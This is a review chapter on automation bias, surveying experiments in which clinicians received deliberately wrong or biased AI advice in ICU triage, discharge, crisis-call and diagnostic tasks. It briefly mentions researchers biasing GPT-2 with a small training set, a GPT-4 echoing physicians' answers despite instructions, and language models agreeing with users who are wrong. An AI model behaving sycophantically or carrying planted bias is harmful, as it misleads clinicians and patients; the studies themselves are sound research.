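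The experiments closest to emergency department triage are about who gets an intensive care bed, whether a patient with chest pain should go to the emergency department, and whether a patient with cancer and COVID-19 can go home. The others are about diagnosis, or whether to send police or medical help in response to a crisis call. None of them had nurses assign acuity levels in an emergency department.

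### How far advice moves a physician

When intensive care beds run short, triage can mean deciding who gets one and who receives only palliative care. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, simulated this decision with 32 physicians at the Medical University of Vienna. Each physician had four hours to review the records of the same 59 real patients, all critically ill on ordinary wards. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of survival with intensive care and then saw an estimate from software. The physician then returned to the record, gave a second estimate, and chose intensive or palliative care.

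The researchers measured the software's influence with the weight on advice defined earlier, which can be written as:

weight on advice = (first estimate − second estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice)

Suppose a physician first gives a patient a 56% chance of survival, the software's estimate is 44%, and the physician settles on 52%. The physician has moved 4 of the 12 percentage points toward the software's estimate, so the weight is 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33. The study's medians were also a weight of 0.33 and a move of 4 percentage points.

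The physicians admitted nearly everyone they rated above 70% and almost nobody they rated below 30%, so small changes in rating mattered most in between. On the fitted curve, a four-point drop in rating, from 56% to 52%, corresponds to a drop in the chance of admission from about 69% to about 55%.

The median combines two different responses to the advice. In 30% of ratings the weight was 0, so the physician did not move towards the advice. In the remaining ratings the median weight was 0.5, so physicians who moved typically went halfway. Going halfway can be sensible, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates reduces the typical error by about 29%. But a physician who does it out of habit also moves halfway towards every bad estimate. A triage nurse often can't go halfway, because there is no triage level between 2 and 3.

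Laxar and colleagues designed the session to be overwhelming and expected physicians to give more weight to advice as they tired. The physicians sped up, from a median of 198 seconds on the first patient to 152 on the last, but the weight stayed the same. It was 0.37 for residents and 0.25 for board-certified physicians, a difference that could be due to chance. Three or four hours of reading may be too short to show the effect of a night shift. Laxar and colleagues cite another experiment in which sleep deprivation increased the weight people gave to advice.

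The physicians rated their overall trust in the software at a median of 4 out of 10. Those who trusted it more gave it more weight, but it also influenced physicians who trusted it little. Most seem to have been aware of the software's influence, since their own ratings of that influence correlated closely with the measured weight (0.81).

The weight measures how much physicians changed their estimates, not whether they could recognise bad advice. A weight of 0.5 could improve one decision and worsen another, and Laxar and colleagues did not deliberately include wrong estimates.

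### What an explanation adds

Hospitals often hope that explanations will help clinicians detect errors. In the Vienna experiment, the software explained its estimate for a random half of the ratings with a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced it most. The researchers had generated the chart's values at random and mixed real factors with fictional ones. The software gave the same estimate with or without the chart.

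The physicians gave the advice a median weight of 0.31 with the chart of random values and 0.35 without it. The meaningless explanation therefore didn't make them follow the advice more or reject it, although some questioned factors in the chart. But at least seven months after their sessions, the physicians who could remember gave the version with the chart a median trust of 7 out of 10 and the version without it 4. A hospital that relied on staff opinions to judge explanations could therefore have chosen the meaningless one.

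Real explanations have not clearly done better. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the image areas behind each prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit, but it tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so any explanation that made people follow the advice more often would have looked helpful.

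Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan tested systematically biased AI models, with and without explanations, in a vignette survey published in JAMA in 2023. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) cites that survey as evidence that clinicians who rely on wrong predictions can make wrong diagnoses, and lists it among studies in which explanations had mixed effects.

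The form of an explanation may matter more than whether one is given. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade-press report on a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists were most accurate when a language model explained its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, even though doctors are familiar with such lists. A plausible reason is that readers can check the individual claims in step-by-step reasoning against the image.

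### Two patients who should not have gone home

An explanation can only describe what the software took into account. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, planted errors caused by something the software had left out. They tested CORONET, a tool that helps clinicians decide whether to admit a patient with cancer and COVID-19. It scores the patient from 0 to 3 and recommends discharge if the score is below 1.

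Twenty-three clinicians, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists, each judged ten invented patients. For the first five, they saw only the score and the recommendation. For the last five, they also saw a plot comparing the patient with earlier patients and a bar chart of the inputs' Shapley values.

Each set of five included one patient whom CORONET wrongly recommended sending home. One of these patients, Daniel, had lymphoma and had received chemotherapy three days earlier. He also had kidney problems and tumour lysis syndrome, in which dying cancer cells release their contents into the blood. The other, Christine, also needed admission because of recent chemotherapy. CORONET assesses only how severe the COVID-19 is, so its low scores did not reflect the reasons these two patients were in danger.

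Of the 23 clinicians, 15 sent Daniel home and 11 sent Christine home. When the recommendation was right, they chose the correct action in almost 90% of decisions. The difference strongly suggests that the wrong advice misled them, but the experiment had no group without advice, so some may have sent Daniel home anyway. Wysocki and colleagues argue that the ten cases were equally difficult, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

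Four more clinicians got Christine's case right than Daniel's, and only Christine's score came with an explanation. This is weak evidence that explanations help, because the two patients had different problems and every clinician saw them in the same order. CORONET doesn't consider complications of chemotherapy, so the bar chart explaining her score couldn't have shown that danger. To catch the error, a clinician had to know about this omission and notice that the patient might have such a complication.

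The same applies to a triage nurse whose risk model uses vital signs and the main complaint. The model's list of reasons will be accurate but may omit the fact that should change the triage level. Teaching staff what information a tool doesn't use could therefore be more useful than giving them a longer list of what it used, though Wysocki and colleagues did not test such training.

### The time it takes to disagree

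Wysocki and colleagues also recorded how long the clinicians took over each patient. The medians were:

| | Clinician agreed with the tool | Clinician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score and explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

With explanations, disagreeing took 46 seconds longer than agreeing, about a third of the average triage assessment time in the study of chest pain and breathlessness described earlier. A nurse with patients waiting therefore has a reason to agree whether or not the advice is right.

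The clinicians chose whether to agree or disagree, which weakens the comparison. They may have disagreed more often about puzzling patients, who would have taken longer anyway. Practice could also explain some of the faster agreement, since the cases with explanations always came last. The rise from 61 to 84 seconds could be due to chance.

To explain the times, Wysocki and colleagues suggest that clinicians who already agree with the tool may skim the explanation for confirmation, which is a form of confirmation bias. Clinicians who disagree may use it to reconsider, which could protect them from accepting bad advice. Neither effect helps in the most dangerous cases, where the clinician and the tool make the same mistake. The clinician then has no disagreement to prompt a second look, and the explanation may only shorten their initial review.

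Nine of the 23 clinicians hurried even though no patients were waiting. They finished the questionnaire in under 15 minutes and spent less than six minutes in total on the ten written cases. Their haste may make the study more like real triage than intended.

### An instruction or a warning

The tests of AI alone showed that a stigmatising detail in a record can worsen a language model's advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested how 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise responded to biased advice. Each participant read eight call summaries from a fictional crisis line, each about a man having a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

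The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion, so the same summary could describe a White man to one participant and a Black man to another. One group of participants received no advice. The others received advice from either an unbiased language model or one that the researchers had biased to recommend calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. They created that bias by training an older model, GPT-2, on just 2,000 short sentences.

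The wording of the advice also varied. Some participants read an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others read a warning, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model's output favoured medical help, the first group read a recommendation for medical help and the second group saw no flag.

The results are odds ratios. A value of 1 means race or religion made no difference, and a value above 1 means participants were more likely to call the police for Black or Muslim men.

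| | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Black compared with White men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, Black compared with White men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four values for the biased instruction are statistically significant. An odds ratio of 1.54 means that if clinicians would call the police for 30% of White men, they would call the police for about 40% of Black men in the same situation. Medical training gave the clinicians no clear protection, as their odds ratios were close to those of the non-experts.

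The evidence that wording matters is stronger than this table suggests. The uncertainty ranges for 1.54 (1.06 to 2.25) and 1.12 (0.76 to 1.65) overlap, so those two figures alone do not settle whether wording matters. Adam and colleagues also measured how much the advice changed the odds of calling the police, whoever the man was. For clinicians, a biased instruction to call the police multiplied the odds by 2.82 (1.81 to 4.40), while a biased flag multiplied them by 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33), and these ranges do not overlap.

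However, clinicians also followed the flags less closely than the instructions when the model was unbiased, with odds ratios of 1.57 and 2.74. Flags leave clinicians free to ignore good advice as well as bad, and ignoring good advice is under-reliance. Adam and colleagues analysed disparities and adherence, not how many decisions were correct, so the experiment does not show which wording would produce better decisions overall.

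Clinicians responded to unbiased flags but not to biased ones, possibly because they noticed the bias. Adam and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the biased model recommended the police more often overall and clinicians may just have found that excessive. Participants showed no bias when they had no advice, but Adam and colleagues acknowledge that stating a man's race outright may have put them on guard, so this result may not hold when people infer race from a name or a voice.

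A triage tool that displays "level 3" provides something close to an instruction, while one that displays a risk of deterioration provides something closer to a flag. This distinction can disappear if the hospital's rules attach an action to each risk score. For example, if a nurse must assign level 2 whenever a number turns red, the red number is an instruction.

### When the software withholds its prediction

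Selective prediction can also limit the harm from bad advice. The software hides any prediction likely to be unreliable and leaves the decision to the clinician. Developers usually assume that the clinician will then decide as if the software did not exist. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states.

The clinicians rated how likely each of three conditions (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) was to have caused a patient's acute respiratory failure, and then chose treatments. Each clinician judged three patients without AI and six with it. For about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, the software replaced its worst predictions with the message "the model defers to you". Those clinicians had to correctly answer a question to show they understood that the message didn't indicate whether the patient had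 the condition.

The researchers then compared decisions about the 28 patient-condition pairs for which the software was nearly always wrong:

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Absent conditions that clinicians diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present conditions that clinicians missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

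Hiding the bad predictions brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its level without AI, though clinicians now made fewer false diagnoses and missed more real ones. The increase in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, could be due to chance. For treatment, missed cases rose by 35% relative to no AI, which was statistically significant.

This trade matters in triage because the two errors, like over-triage and under-triage, harm different people. When emergencies are rare, overall accuracy can improve even as clinicians miss more of them. Suppose a tool withholds its prediction for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are critically ill, and clinicians make diagnostic errors at the rates in the table. Without AI, they would raise about 257 false alarms and miss about 20 critically ill patients. If they were told that the tool was withholding its prediction, they would raise about 200 false alarms and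 miss about 23 critically ill patients. They would make over 50 fewer errors overall but miss three or four more critically ill patients. The table's rates are for hospital inpatients with lung failure, not triage patients, so this example shows only how such a trade could work.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the missed cases. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the comprehension question. They may also have focused on the conditions for which the software showed a score. Finally, the message may have made the case seem harder and led them to overthink it, as they rated cases as slightly more difficult when the software withheld a prediction.

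The first explanation resembles an error of omission, although here the software displayed a message that it was withholding advice. An emergency call-taker who sees no alert usually gets no such message, and cannot tell whether the software found nothing or its analysis was inconclusive.

The experiment favored selective prediction in one way, because the researchers already knew which predictions were wrong and chose which ones to hide, allowing only a few mistakes. Real software has to estimate how reliable its predictions are, and it can assign high confidence to wrong ones.

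If all errors count equally, showing clinicians every prediction helped more than it hurt overall. Seeing the prediction raised their accuracy from 80% to 85% for conditions the software mostly got right and lowered it by 10 points for those it mostly got wrong. On those figures, showing every prediction helps on balance unless more than about a third of predictions fall in the unreliable group. For this software, the share was 28 of 135, or about a fifth.

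Wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 21 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but by only 6 points among physicians. The study was too small to test this difference reliably. Nurses do most triage, but the study included only 14 nurse practitioners, none of whom was doing the job of a triage nurse.

### Who gives an opinion first

A hospital can also choose when the advice appears. A nurse who has to commit to a triage level before seeing the recommendation can compare it with her own judgement, whereas a nurse who sees the recommendation first may build her assessment around it.

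*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-first and physician-first diagnosis among 70 American physicians. The trial used a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. The physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. In one group, the AI analysed each case first. In the other, the physicians wrote down their diagnoses and next steps before seeing the AI's analysis, then kept or revised them. The AI could also summarise where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

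Physicians scored 75% on average without AI, 82% when the AI gave the second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference much below 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians scored significantly higher, by 8.9%, when the AI gave the first opinion.

This doesn't show that advice should come first in triage. The AI scored about 87% alone, well above the unaided physicians, so following it more closely was likely to raise their scores. Following an unreliable tool more closely could lower them. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial cannot show which order helps physicians catch one. In the second-opinion group, where the researchers could compare each physician's answers before and after the advice, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps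 rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Asking the physician first also had an unexpected effect on the AI's answers. In that group, physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI was instructed to disregard them in its analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when they were included in the input, and 3% of the time when they were not. A physician may mistake this overlap for independent agreement when the AI has partly repeated the physician's own answer.

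A hospital that wants the triage nurse to decide first should therefore withhold her decision, and any guess at a diagnosis, from the software until the software has made its own recommendation. This is easier with a risk model that uses vital signs than with a language model that processes everything she has typed.

One physician in the trial caught a factual error. The AI had stated that a patient had a fever, but the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold. The mistake was easy to check because the number was in the case. The AI immediately agreed when the physician pointed it out, but this is weak evidence that it recognized the error, since language models also tend to agree with users who are wrong.

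Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the second-opinion order for a triage question in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient in an ordinary clinic. The patient, who had retired at 65, had felt tired and slightly breathless after a walk but now felt better. The patient's father had had a heart attack in his early sixties. The correct answer was to give full-dose aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department.

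Only 12% of the physicians chose the correct triage option at first. The other 88% under-triaged: 62% wanted an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26% wanted to see the patient again in a week. All the physicians then read correct advice from GPT-4 and could change their answers. Across all four questions in the study, average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a White man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. Many of the gains came on the triage question.

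Physicians who are this willing to accept correct advice might accept wrong advice just as readily. Goh and colleagues saw such wrong advice when they gave the same case to later versions of ChatGPT, which sometimes recommended the stress test within two or three days. Had the physicians received that answer, it would have matched the mistake most of them made on their own.

GPT-4 also had an advantage in this experiment. It received a written description of the patient's ECG that named a subtle change, while the physicians had to interpret an image of the ECG, and some missed the change. Goh and colleagues doubt that this affected the results much, because the patient's overall risk category would have been the same either way.

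### Language-model advice with planted errors

Few researchers have deliberately put errors into a chatbot's advice and then let physicians decide whether to read it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a randomised trial with this design. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participating physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wished. Its suggestions were error-free for one group, while the researchers inserted clinically significant mistakes for the other. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, presents the voluntary consultation as the main novelty.

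About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and the physicians exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning despite their training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

Automation bias may not explain the whole difference between the groups. The comparison group received correct suggestions, which can raise scores, as the trials by Everett and by Goh suggest. A physician who caught every planted error would still have lacked that help and could have scored lower for that reason alone. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the harm done by wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice.

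Voluntary use, by contrast, made the measured effect smaller, because physicians who never opened ChatGPT could not be misled by it. If advice affects only the people who read it, and about 70% did, the effect on them was about 1.4 times the average difference (1 ÷ 0.7). A triage tool that puts its recommendation on every nurse's screen would reach all of them.

A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah describes a test of a possible remedy. Physicians again judge six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, now version 5.1, and half of the suggestions contain serious errors. One group also sees the software's general accuracy and a coloured confidence signal for each case. Such a signal can help only if it differs between right and wrong answers. In the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the chatbots' own confidence ratings singled out none of the missed emergencies.

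### What a written case leaves out

Clinicians reading a written case can't watch the patient's breathing, repeat a blood pressure reading or ask about chemotherapy. These are the checks most likely to expose a tool's mistake, so their absence makes errors harder to catch than at the bedside. But someone has also gathered the facts in advance and removed most of the clutter, which makes errors easier to catch. Every clinician could read about Daniel's chemotherapy on the page, whereas a nurse at a real desk might have had to ask about it between interruptions. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

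Clinicians in written-case experiments also have no colleague to consult, and their decisions are usually final. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object to experiments that treat advice as something a clinician simply accepts or rejects. They argue that in practice even an incorrect AI diagnosis may lead a clinician to order a test or arrange an early follow-up, which could still help the patient. Similarly, a triage nurse who accepts an incorrect level 3 can return to the patient half an hour later, so an experiment that records only her first decision would count an error she might have corrected. Simulations can restore some of these conditions. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, for example, physicians examined a mannequin while an experimenter played the bedside nurse.

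In a written-case experiment, a wrong answer has no consequences for patients or participants. In Jabbour and colleagues' survey, clinicians answered anonymously, took about 20 minutes and received a $50 gift card. The researchers note that clinicians may feel more pressure to be accurate in practice, which could change how much they rely on AI. Written cases cannot establish whether that pressure would make clinicians check more carefully or make them readier to follow a recommendation they could later cite to justify their decision.

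The researchers also decide how often the advice is wrong. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a 2021 experiment in Japan, the AI's list lacked the correct diagnosis in 8 of 16 cases. Wysocki and colleagues planted 2 errors in 10. By comparison, the Hong Kong model described earlier under-triaged about one patient in 60 when it worked from the notes alone. Researchers need frequent errors because an experiment with one in 60 would require far more cases. But participants who have just seen the software fail on several patients have more reason to examine its next recommendation closely than a nurse who has seen 59 sound ones.

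## Simulated bedside studies of unsafe recommendations

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) simulated an intensive care ward at Imperial College London to test whether doctors would stop dangerous AI advice.

The doctors in this study chose drug doses for patients already in intensive care. This is treatment rather than triage, since they did not have to decide who should go first. But like triage nurses, they had to assess a sick patient from a few sources and then judge whether a conflicting recommendation was dangerous. The results bear on how clinicians notice a bad recommendation, but they can't be used to estimate how often triage nurses would notice one.

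### Six patients with sepsis

Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each did a simulated ward round of six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor read a handover note and a paper chart of observations and blood results, watched a vital signs monitor, and could examine a mannequin. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave only standardised answers.

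The doctor then chose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels) for the next hour. The doctor also rated their confidence and said whether they would like a senior colleague's support, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves. After that, a large screen showed the AI's doses with four kinds of explanation. The doctor answered the same questions again, then said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the patient the AI's recommended doses. This last question was meant to separate ordinary disagreement from a belief that the dose was unsafe.

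The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI, and gave each doctor four safe ones and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were for far too much or far too little of one or both drugs, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. The recommendation for the first patient was always safe, so that the doctors would start with some trust in the system.

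### What the doctors stopped

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, or about 63 of 76 and 44 of 152.

In the abstract, Festor and colleagues report that doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations. Nine percentage points of that figure come from doctors who did not stop the unsafe dose but asked for senior help, which the paper counts as a rejection because a senior doctor would most likely have stopped it. The abstract compares this 92% with 29% for safe recommendations, a figure that counts only stops. Doctors also asked for help in 36% of the trials with safe recommendations, so by the same rule they rejected between 36% and 65% of them. The gap between safe and unsafe recommendations is still large, but smaller than in the abstract.

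Some of the 29% probably reflects disagreement about how to treat sepsis, for which nobody knows the best doses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that its 19 doctors' first fluid doses differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 ml an hour. Doctors may therefore disagree about whether a particular dose is unsafe. However, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings, although they came from the same university's critical care research group.

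Doctors may recognise a recommended dose as dangerous and stop it, yet still move their own prescription slightly towards it. They changed their prescriptions in 46% of all trials after seeing the AI's doses. Fluid doses shifted by an average of 80 ml an hour after safe advice and 40 ml an hour after unsafe advice, but vasopressor doses shifted more after unsafe advice (0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01). The weight doctors gave to the advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

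### Asking a colleague

A clinician who doubts a recommendation can also ask someone else. Before seeing any advice, the doctors wanted senior help or a second opinion in 40% of trials. This rose to 57% after unsafe advice and fell to 36% after safe advice.

Junior doctors (under five years in intensive care) asked for help in 70% of trials, and senior doctors in 28%. The two groups stopped unsafe recommendations at similar rates, 79% and 83%, and the difference could be due to chance. (These rates don't quite average to the overall 83%; the gap is about one trial.) Juniors stopped or asked for help with 94% of unsafe recommendations, and seniors 91%. Juniors seem to have made up for any weakness in detection by asking for help more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that junior doctors should perhaps use some tools only where they can get senior advice.

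The requests for a senior doctor were hypothetical, since none came. Senior doctors in the study also failed to stop about one in six unsafe recommendations. If a consulted senior did no better, the combined rate would be about 90% instead of 92%, which is still high.

Asking for a second opinion is less practical in triage. A triage nurse who wanted one for a third of her patients would need a colleague constantly available and would add to the interruptions already common there. A hospital also could not use such requests to find bad recommendations, because the doctors would have made most of their requests without any AI advice.

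Colleagues can also persuade doctors to accept an unsafe recommendation. Each doctor received two unsafe recommendations. For one of them, after the doctor had said whether they would stop it, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Of the 38 doctors, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had wanted to stop the unsafe dose but agreed to let it run.

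Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. A stranger reading from a script is probably less persuasive than a nurse the doctor has worked with for years. The roles would also differ at a triage desk, where the nurse makes the decision and the person arguing against it may be a doctor or a more senior nurse. The simulation did not test whether clinicians keep to their decisions when someone with more authority disagrees.

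### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for half of them. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. After the recommendation appeared, fixations on the AI screen averaged 700 when the advice was safe and 960 when it was unsafe, an increase of 37%. The doctors did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

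The doctors most likely caught the errors by comparing the AI's dose with their own. They had assessed the patient and committed to a dose before the screen came on, so they would have noticed an extreme recommendation immediately, without needing to investigate it. The eye-tracking data can't prove this, because a doctor can think about a chart without looking at it again.

Fixations on the AI's explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a difference. For a given patient, the explanations were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so reading them more closely could not have shown a doctor which it was. This made the study a poor test of what a good explanation might do. The doctors still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings of the four types of explanation did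 not correlate with how much they had looked at each.

Comparing the advice with their own answer works for doctors only if they have an answer and it is roughly right. Festor and colleagues checked whether doctors whose first doses were unusual were more likely to accept unsafe advice. The doctors who missed the largest number of unsafe recommendations started further from the average dose, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

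### If one recommendation in a hundred were unsafe

One recommendation in three was unsafe in the simulation, so about 63 of the 107 stops, or 59%, were warranted. A hospital would not use a tool that was dangerous a third of the time. If *u* is the share of recommendations that are unsafe, and doctors keep to the study's stopping rates, the share of their stops that are warranted is

0.83*u* ÷ (0.83*u* + 0.29(1 − *u*))

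For 1,000 recommendations, this gives:

| Unsafe recommendations | Total stops | Warranted stops | Unsafe recommendations not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 470 | 277 (59%) | 57 |
| 1 in 10 | 344 | 83 (24%) | 17 |
| 1 in 100 | 295 | 8 (3%) | 2 |

This is the same calculation as for the positive predictive value of an alert, but with the doctor raising the alarm. In the last row, doctors catch eight of the ten unsafe recommendations, yet 97% of the recommendations they stop are safe. A manager who looked only at the record of overrides might conclude that the staff were obstructive and tell them to follow the tool more often. For half of the stops to be justified at this error rate, doctors would have to stop fewer than 1% of safe recommendations while still catching 83% of unsafe ones.

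After weeks of sound advice, doctors would probably stop a smaller share of recommendations than they did in the study, including a smaller share of unsafe ones. Signal detection theory can give a rough estimate of the effect. It assumes that each recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion, higher on average for unsafe ones, and that doctors stop those above a certain threshold. In the theory's simplest version, suspicion follows one bell curve for safe recommendations and another of equal width for unsafe ones. The study's rates would then imply that doctors who raised their threshold until they stopped only 5% of safe recommendations would stop about 45% of unsafe ones. About 8% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe.

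Doctors might still notice extreme doses however much they trusted the tool, so detection might fall less than this. Festor and colleagues' experiment lasted about an hour per doctor, so it could not show how the rates change over months.

### Why the doctors rejected so much

An 83% stopping rate is far better than most results from written cases. Most clinicians in Wysocki and colleagues' experiment wrongly sent home Daniel, the patient with lymphoma. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 50 family doctors in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

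The main reason is probably that the planted doses were deliberately extreme. The companion eye-tracking paper describes the results as a lower bound on how readily doctors follow dangerous advice, and its authors expect different behaviour with borderline recommendations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, involved more ordinary errors. The physician's first diagnosis matched the software's wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when the software displayed it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when the software kept it hidden.

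The difference between 57% and 40% could be due to chance. The 40% matters more here because it shows how often physicians made the same mistake without prompting. Plausible wrong advice often coincides with a doctor's own errors, but the extreme doses rarely did, because few intensive care doctors would sharply increase a vasopressor for someone whose blood pressure is already high.

Other features of the simulation made it easier to reject recommendations. The doctors had no time limit, and those with eye-tracking data took 5.4 minutes per patient on average, more than twice as long as the average triage assessment in the study of chest pain and breathlessness. The researchers told the doctors that the system had performed well on past data but that nobody had tested it on new patients as they came in. For every recommendation, they also asked the doctor whether to stop it. A nurse using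 an established triage tool doesn't get that warning or that question.

Frequent errors may have made the doctors wary, but they cannot be the whole explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, and radiologists still often followed the wrong ones.

The realistic room might have made the doctors more careful, but the team's earlier written version of the task can't show whether it did. Nagendran and colleagues had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe the same two drugs for patients described on a computer screen, taking about 80 seconds per patient. The advice came from a real system, the AI Clinician, which had learned from the records of 17,083 patients. Between doctors who saw its advice and doctors who saw none, fluid doses differed by 90 ml an hour and vasopressor doses by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Showing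 doctors what others had prescribed for similar patients had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant.

The 90 ml is close to the 80 ml shift after safe advice in the simulation, although one figure compares different doctors and the other compares the same doctor before and after. The written version did not include deliberately unsafe doses or ask doctors whether they would stop one, so it has no rejection rate to compare with the 83%. To measure the effect of the bedside setting, researchers would have to show doctors the same unsafe recommendations both on paper and at the simulated bedside.

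### Subtler errors under time pressure

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, came closer to the pace of an emergency department, though their experiment took place online and without a mannequin. Surgeons, physicians and a nurse practitioner watched videos about 12 injured children in which a voice reported the findings as a resuscitation team would hear them. The reports lasted 91 seconds on average, after which the clinicians had 30 more seconds on a countdown clock to decide, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The task resembles the first decision point of the Emergency Severity Index, which is whether a patient needs a lifesaving intervention, but these children were already past triage and in the resuscitation room.

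For six of the children, the display added recommendations from a simulated AI at the end of the report. Three of the 12 recommendations each clinician saw were wrong, all in borderline cases. The clinicians knew only that the system could occasionally make mistakes.

The analysis covered 34 clinicians, who made 102 decisions in which the recommendation was wrong. In 31 of these, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the other 71, the final answer was right 36 times and wrong 34 times, and time ran out once. Most of the wrong answers did not come from following the advice, because 26 of the 34 were already in place when it appeared. Clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only two decisions. In another 12, they answered only after the advice appeared, and six of those answers were wrong.

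Answering early thus did much to protect clinicians against wrong advice, but it also often kept them from accepting correct advice. In 66 of the decisions with a correct recommendation, the clinician's answer was wrong when the recommendation appeared. The clinician switched to the right answer in only 15 of these and kept the wrong one in the other 51, which is under-reliance. Clinicians abandoned their answer more often when the advice was right (15 of 66) than when it was wrong (2 of 31), so they may have had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but the numbers are small.

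Mastrianni and colleagues cite two experiments with non-experts that fit this pattern. When advice came first, people under time pressure were less likely to abandon it if it was wrong. When people answered before seeing the advice, time pressure made them less likely to change their answer. Time pressure therefore seems to make people more likely to keep whichever answer came first, and a tool that displays a triage level as soon as the nurse enters the vital signs may do so before the nurse has chosen one.

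Overall, the clinicians did better with the AI's information and recommendations than without AI (odds ratio 1.80). Some of that advantage was there before any recommendation appeared. When clinicians gave their final answers while the report was still playing, they were right 64% of the time in cases with AI information and recommendations, and 56% in cases without AI. The display summarised the child's findings as they came in, which may have helped, although information alone did not significantly improve accuracy.

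No published simulation appears to have planted AI errors in triage itself, and some of the tools that might make one possible are still being designed. Bakidou, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collaboration for prehospital trauma triage*, describe software to help Swedish ambulance crews judge how badly a patient is injured and which hospital to choose. They held a workshop with eight participants, including ambulance staff and doctors, and redesigned the screen, but left user testing to later work. The new screen would list the most important facts the crew has not yet entered, which might help with errors caused by missing information.

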